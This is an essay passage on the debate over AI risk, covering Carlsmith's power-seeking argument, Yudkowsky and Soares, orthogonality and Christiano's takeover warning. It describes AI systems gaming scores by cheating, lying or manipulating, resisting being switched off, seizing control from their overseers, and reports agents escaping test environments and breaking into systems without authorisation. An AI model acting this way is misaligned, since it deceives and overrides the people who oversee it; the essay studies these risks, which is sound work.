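Forecasters have behaved similarly in both eras. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted machines with general superhuman intelligence within a decade. In 2024 Sam Altman expected them within four or five years, and Elon Musk within one or two. Arguably, people who build thinking machines tend to expect success too soon, whatever "AI" is taken to mean. This is a good reason to distrust their dates, but a much weaker reason to think such machines will never arrive, because someone who is thirty years early can still be right about what is coming. Sceptics have also been wrong in the other direction, as Alain Connes was when he said the great open problems of mathematics were out of reach of computers.

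### Warning signs that stop counting

The AI effect can also turn into an argument about safety:

1. If a machine could do a certain task, we should worry, because the task takes intelligence.
2. A machine now does the task.
3. We can see how it does the task, and it isn't using intelligence.
4. So we needn't worry.

In this argument, the meaning of "intelligence" shifts from the ability to do something difficult to an inner quality, such as understanding, that the machine turns out not to have. The conclusion follows only if that quality was what made the task worrying.

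Some abilities are dangerous in themselves. A program that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software puts patients at risk whether or not it understands what a hospital is. Other abilities are harmless but suggest that a dangerous one is close. People once treated chess as such a sign, and they were right to stop when Deep Blue turned out to be unable to do anything else.

Mathematics is the current example. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as calling this "an extremely alarming warning shot". He asks what would happen if machine learning, the research that makes these systems better,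 made a similar sudden advance. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, though it also attracts more attention and investment.

One can resist this inference by explaining why the success might not carry over. For instance, machine learning experiments can take weeks, and no program can certify their results the way a proof checker certifies a theorem. Denying that the machine did real mathematics isn't enough, because it still got the result. Eugenia Cheng's helicopter likewise got to the top, even if flying there had nothing to do with mountaineering.

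### One word, one budget of attention

Critics of the warnings often say that they distract from harm that is happening already:

1. AI harms people today, for example through biased decisions and surveillance.
2. Some people want attention for a catastrophe that AI might cause later.
3. There is only so much attention for AI.
4. So attention to the catastrophe comes at the expense of those whom AI harms today.

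A 2023 editorial in *Nature* advised people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes this advice and asks why we shouldn't care about both.

The argument that worrying about an AI takeover distracts from AI's present harms goes wrong in assuming that all concerns about AI share one limited supply of attention. Its premises about harm concern different systems, such as a bank's credit score and an agent that doesn't exist yet. Without the word "AI", the claim is that people who worry about machines taking over are using up the attention due to borrowers with unfair credit scores. That may be true, but one could say the same of people who worry about floods.

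Whether concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms is a factual question. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating the debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for systems that don't exist. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They found the critics' case largely unsupported. One of their examples is California, whose governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now that California has a law on the most advanced models. One of the paper's authors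 works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, although readers can check the examples for themselves.

An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, cited in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), gives better evidence. People exposed to accounts of existential risk worried more about catastrophe but no less about current harms. The review adds that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The two concerns are more likely to compete for those. For example, a ministry with one AI unit has to divide the unit's time between credit scores and agents, partly because both are called AI.

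Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there are some trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of training data reduces a present harm but may do nothing about existential risk. But *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm existing systems do to society can make other existential risks worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from one that builds up out of many smaller harms. If catastrophe can build up this way, work to reduce today's harms also addresses existential risk.

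### The charge of moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix think the word "AI" distorts the whole alarm about AI and helps the companies people are alarmed about. They argue that because "AI" has no single referent, people who fear it end up picturing one agent with a will of its own. This picture hides the executives and officials who decide what to build and where to use it. It also makes the product look valuable, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be extremely powerful. In their view, protesters who carry pictures of killer robots help advertise what they oppose. Companies can use the same fear to ask for public money to stay ahead of China, or for licensing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

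Luccioni and LaCroix describe warnings about dangerous AI as an inverted *moral panic*. In 1972, the sociologist Stanley Cohen described how newspapers and authorities exaggerate a minor incident into a threat to society and blame it on a group of "folk devils", typically people with little power. With AI, they say, the leading voices of the panic are the heads of AI companies, and the folk devil is an imaginary version of their own software. Haigh makes a similar complaint, using Lee Vinsel's word "critihype" for criticism that feeds hype. His example is a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by hundreds of machine learning experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

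Arguments that AI is dangerous often have an unclear target. Posters at protests against AI show Terminators, four-legged robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. These complaints are about quite different things, and a debate about whether a superintelligence would obey orders does not help residents who object to a data centre because of their water supply.

The claim that the fear is a moral panic is harder to defend. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. But the two sides disagree about whether the fear exceeds the danger, and calling it a panic can't settle the question.

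AI companies may have a motive to exaggerate the danger of AI, which is a reason to check their claims, but the claims may still be true. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the motive is strong, because tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens the public invites regulation. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that worry about extinction grew as a result. They also point out that academics, politicians and others with no product to sell signed the 2023 statement.

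The comparison with tobacco is limited because an AI company can present danger as proof of ability, while no cigarette company could present lung cancer as proof of quality. Warnings may well attract investors and regulators at the same time. Luccioni and LaCroix's better point, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that people who warn about AI ought to specify which systems they mean, who runs them and how those systems would cause harm. That raises Haigh's question again.

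### The threat argument without the word

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful answers. He tells readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that very little depends on the term. His argument has six claims, all about the period up to 2070. They can be restated without "AI":

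| Claim | His probability, if the claims above it are true | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build software that plans, grasps what it would gain from power, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | Mainly whether today's agents already qualify |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Whether narrower tools would do most jobs as well |
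| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power against people's wishes than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | How well training controls a system's aims |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Whether people would respond to smaller incidents in time |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | Whether the machines could win |
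| The result is an existential catastrophe, which ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | Whether the machines might use their power well |

Multiplying the six numbers gives the chance that all the claims are true:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he tried lower and higher values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%.

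The claims that developers can build such software and want to are much easier to believe now than in 2021. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), a Spanish-language report on Christiano's lectures, mentions a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did less than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and do about 40% now. Someone who treats the top two rows as certain and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the rest gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

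None of the six claims depends on the word "AI". They also explain how software could kill us. A system with almost any aim could pursue it better with more money, computers and influence, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

His argument is much stronger than the popular shortcut that people rule over other animals because we are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than us will rule over us. He considers this shortcut suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can influence the machines they build.

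The argument passes the substitution test but could still be unsound, and several of its claims remain open. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes much the same gaps in their case: how hard it is to give a machine the right aims, whether a machine with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

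Swoboda and colleagues quote two replies that address these gaps. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." That would work if one person were deciding, but several companies and countries are competing to build more capable systems. Blake Richards and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would want to keep us alive. This is a good reason to expect no takeover while machines depend on us, but a weaker one if they learn to run the factories.

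Carlsmith thinks the trillion-dollar damage might never happen, partly because he expects smaller incidents first and people may respond to them. That reason gets weaker if people dismiss every incident by saying the system wasn't really intelligent.

Some critics say that people who warn about AI have also changed their argument over the years. Earlier versions often assumed a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Carlsmith thinks the argument has changed somewhat, but that the basic worry, about powerful agents with the wrong objectives, has stayed the same.

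### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a far more confident conclusion than Carlsmith. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence as the work of *predicting* the world and *steering* it towards some outcome. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate. Systems that do this work can differ inside, just as a rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common but both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to hear "artificial intelligence" as "artificial prediction and steering", and don't mind if others define the word differently.

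They separate the two kinds of work because only prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a program thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue tomorrow and a 20% chance that it will be grey. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to the colour that actually appears, it will learn to exaggerate. Claiming to be 100% sure of blue earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. They can fix this by rewarding it with the logarithm of that probability, the same quantity that perplexity uses. If the program says that the chance of blue is *q*, its average reward is then

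$$0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln (1 - q)$$

which is highest when *q* is 0.8. The honest answer earns about −0.50, and claiming 99% earns about −0.93. Training can therefore push good predictors of any design towards the same answers.

No similar pressure pushes systems that are good at steering towards the same goal. Equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. More data will correct a chess program's mistakes about which moves win, but it can't settle whether the program should aim to win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that making a system more capable will automatically improve its predictions but not its aims.

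The review in Reason objects that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise. If intelligence includes steering, then an intelligent machine will steer the world by definition, and we learn nothing about the machines companies actually make. The objection is fair against anyone who argues from the word alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very good prediction itself requires steering, for instance to carry out experiments. This reply is weak because, as the reviewer says, a weather model that can't run experiments will just be less accurate.

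If we replace the word "AI" with its definition, the premise of the argument that AI is dangerous becomes that companies are building systems that both predict and steer better than people do. This premise isn't true by definition, because it could be false, but the evidence increasingly supports it. Companies build agents because customers want systems that can act as well as make predictions.

The reviewer's other example is markets, which predict and steer without anyone controlling them, and have made us rich. They show that predicting and steering are not enough to cause disaster. But the aims of markets come from their buyers and sellers, and the worry is about systems whose aims come from somewhere else.

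### Would a clever machine have good aims?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the threat argument itself equivocates. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the argument as they see it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
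3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the claim about control covers everything human minds can do, including thinking about right and wrong, while in the claim about goals it means only skill at achieving whatever one already wants. The standard illustration is a machine told to make paperclips that turns the whole Earth into them. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to realise that it shouldn't.

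Häggström answers that both premises require only skill at achieving goals. If the machine considered giving up paperclips to protect ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal would usually be a mistake. The machine could fully understand human ethics and still have no reason to follow it. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal. He also leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

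The substitution test supports Häggström against the charge of equivocation. One can say that machines may become better than people at achieving their aims, and that being good at achieving aims doesn't guarantee that the aims are good. Both statements use "aims" and "achieving" in the same sense.

Arguments that AI is dangerous could still be wrong about real machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip machine highly unrealistic because they assume intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two evolved together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

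That is plausible for animals. But a program has no body to keep alive, and if its learning also depends on needs, these would presumably come from whatever its developers rewarded. Carlsmith gives the example of a program trained to lose at chess. As it gets better, it won't discover that it ought to win. The dispute is then about what training rewards, and whether a system learns to want that or something that only resembles it.

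### From bad answers to high scores

Haigh asked how language models could kill us partly because he had a low opinion of them. He called them "engines of bullshit", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who speaks confidently without caring whether what they say is true.

Haigh tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this very well. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching doesn't help, including one in which the host's door reveals the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. Haigh concluded that it was faking its reasoning, and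 he thought a system that writes one word at a time was unlikely to produce new ideas.

The test fairly exposed a weakness of the ChatGPT he used, but the proofs of 2026 refute the wider conclusion. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent programs checked every step, so it couldn't have done this by rearranging familiar text into something that sounded right. In the same year, agents built on language models escaped from test environments, broke into real computer systems and worked together in ways nobody had authorised. This is the start of an answer to "how, exactly?", though it doesn't show that such systems could kill everyone.

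Frankfurt's idea may still be useful, because Christiano's warning is also about systems that make statements without regard to whether they are true, though the systems he describes are highly competent. A system that optimizes only for a high score will produce a correct proof if a proof checker does the scoring, but if a person does the scoring, it may score higher by misleading that person.

Christiano gave the warning in Toronto on November 9, 2026, in the first of three lectures that *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, with the president of the United States as powerless to stop them as you or I would be to stop the American army. This definition doesn't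 require the systems to be conscious or to count as AGI.

His reasons concern how developers train the systems:

1. Developers let a model attempt a task, score the result and strengthen whatever led to a high score.
2. Models trained this way come to want high scores, and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them.
3. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.
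4. A much more capable model might find that the surest way to a high score is to take control away from the people who do the scoring.

Current models provide evidence for every step except the last, which is a prediction. Christiano himself says that in the most serious incident so far, the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In an October interview with BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he described the harm from such incidents as "very small-scale".

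"High risk" is also vague. Christiano says that the risk can't be calculated from a model or a record of similar cases, and that any figure is somebody's opinion. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hopes it is much lower because they won't. According to Infobae, which cites Gizmodo, his estimates in September were 4% within one year and 15% within three. A listener who takes "high" to mean "more likely than not" may therefore hear a much stronger claim than he made. But even a 15% chance of a disaster this size would be alarming, and arguing that the systems aren't really AI wouldn't reduce it. A critic would have to show that developers can train the cheating out of the systems, or that people could still stop the systems if developers can't.
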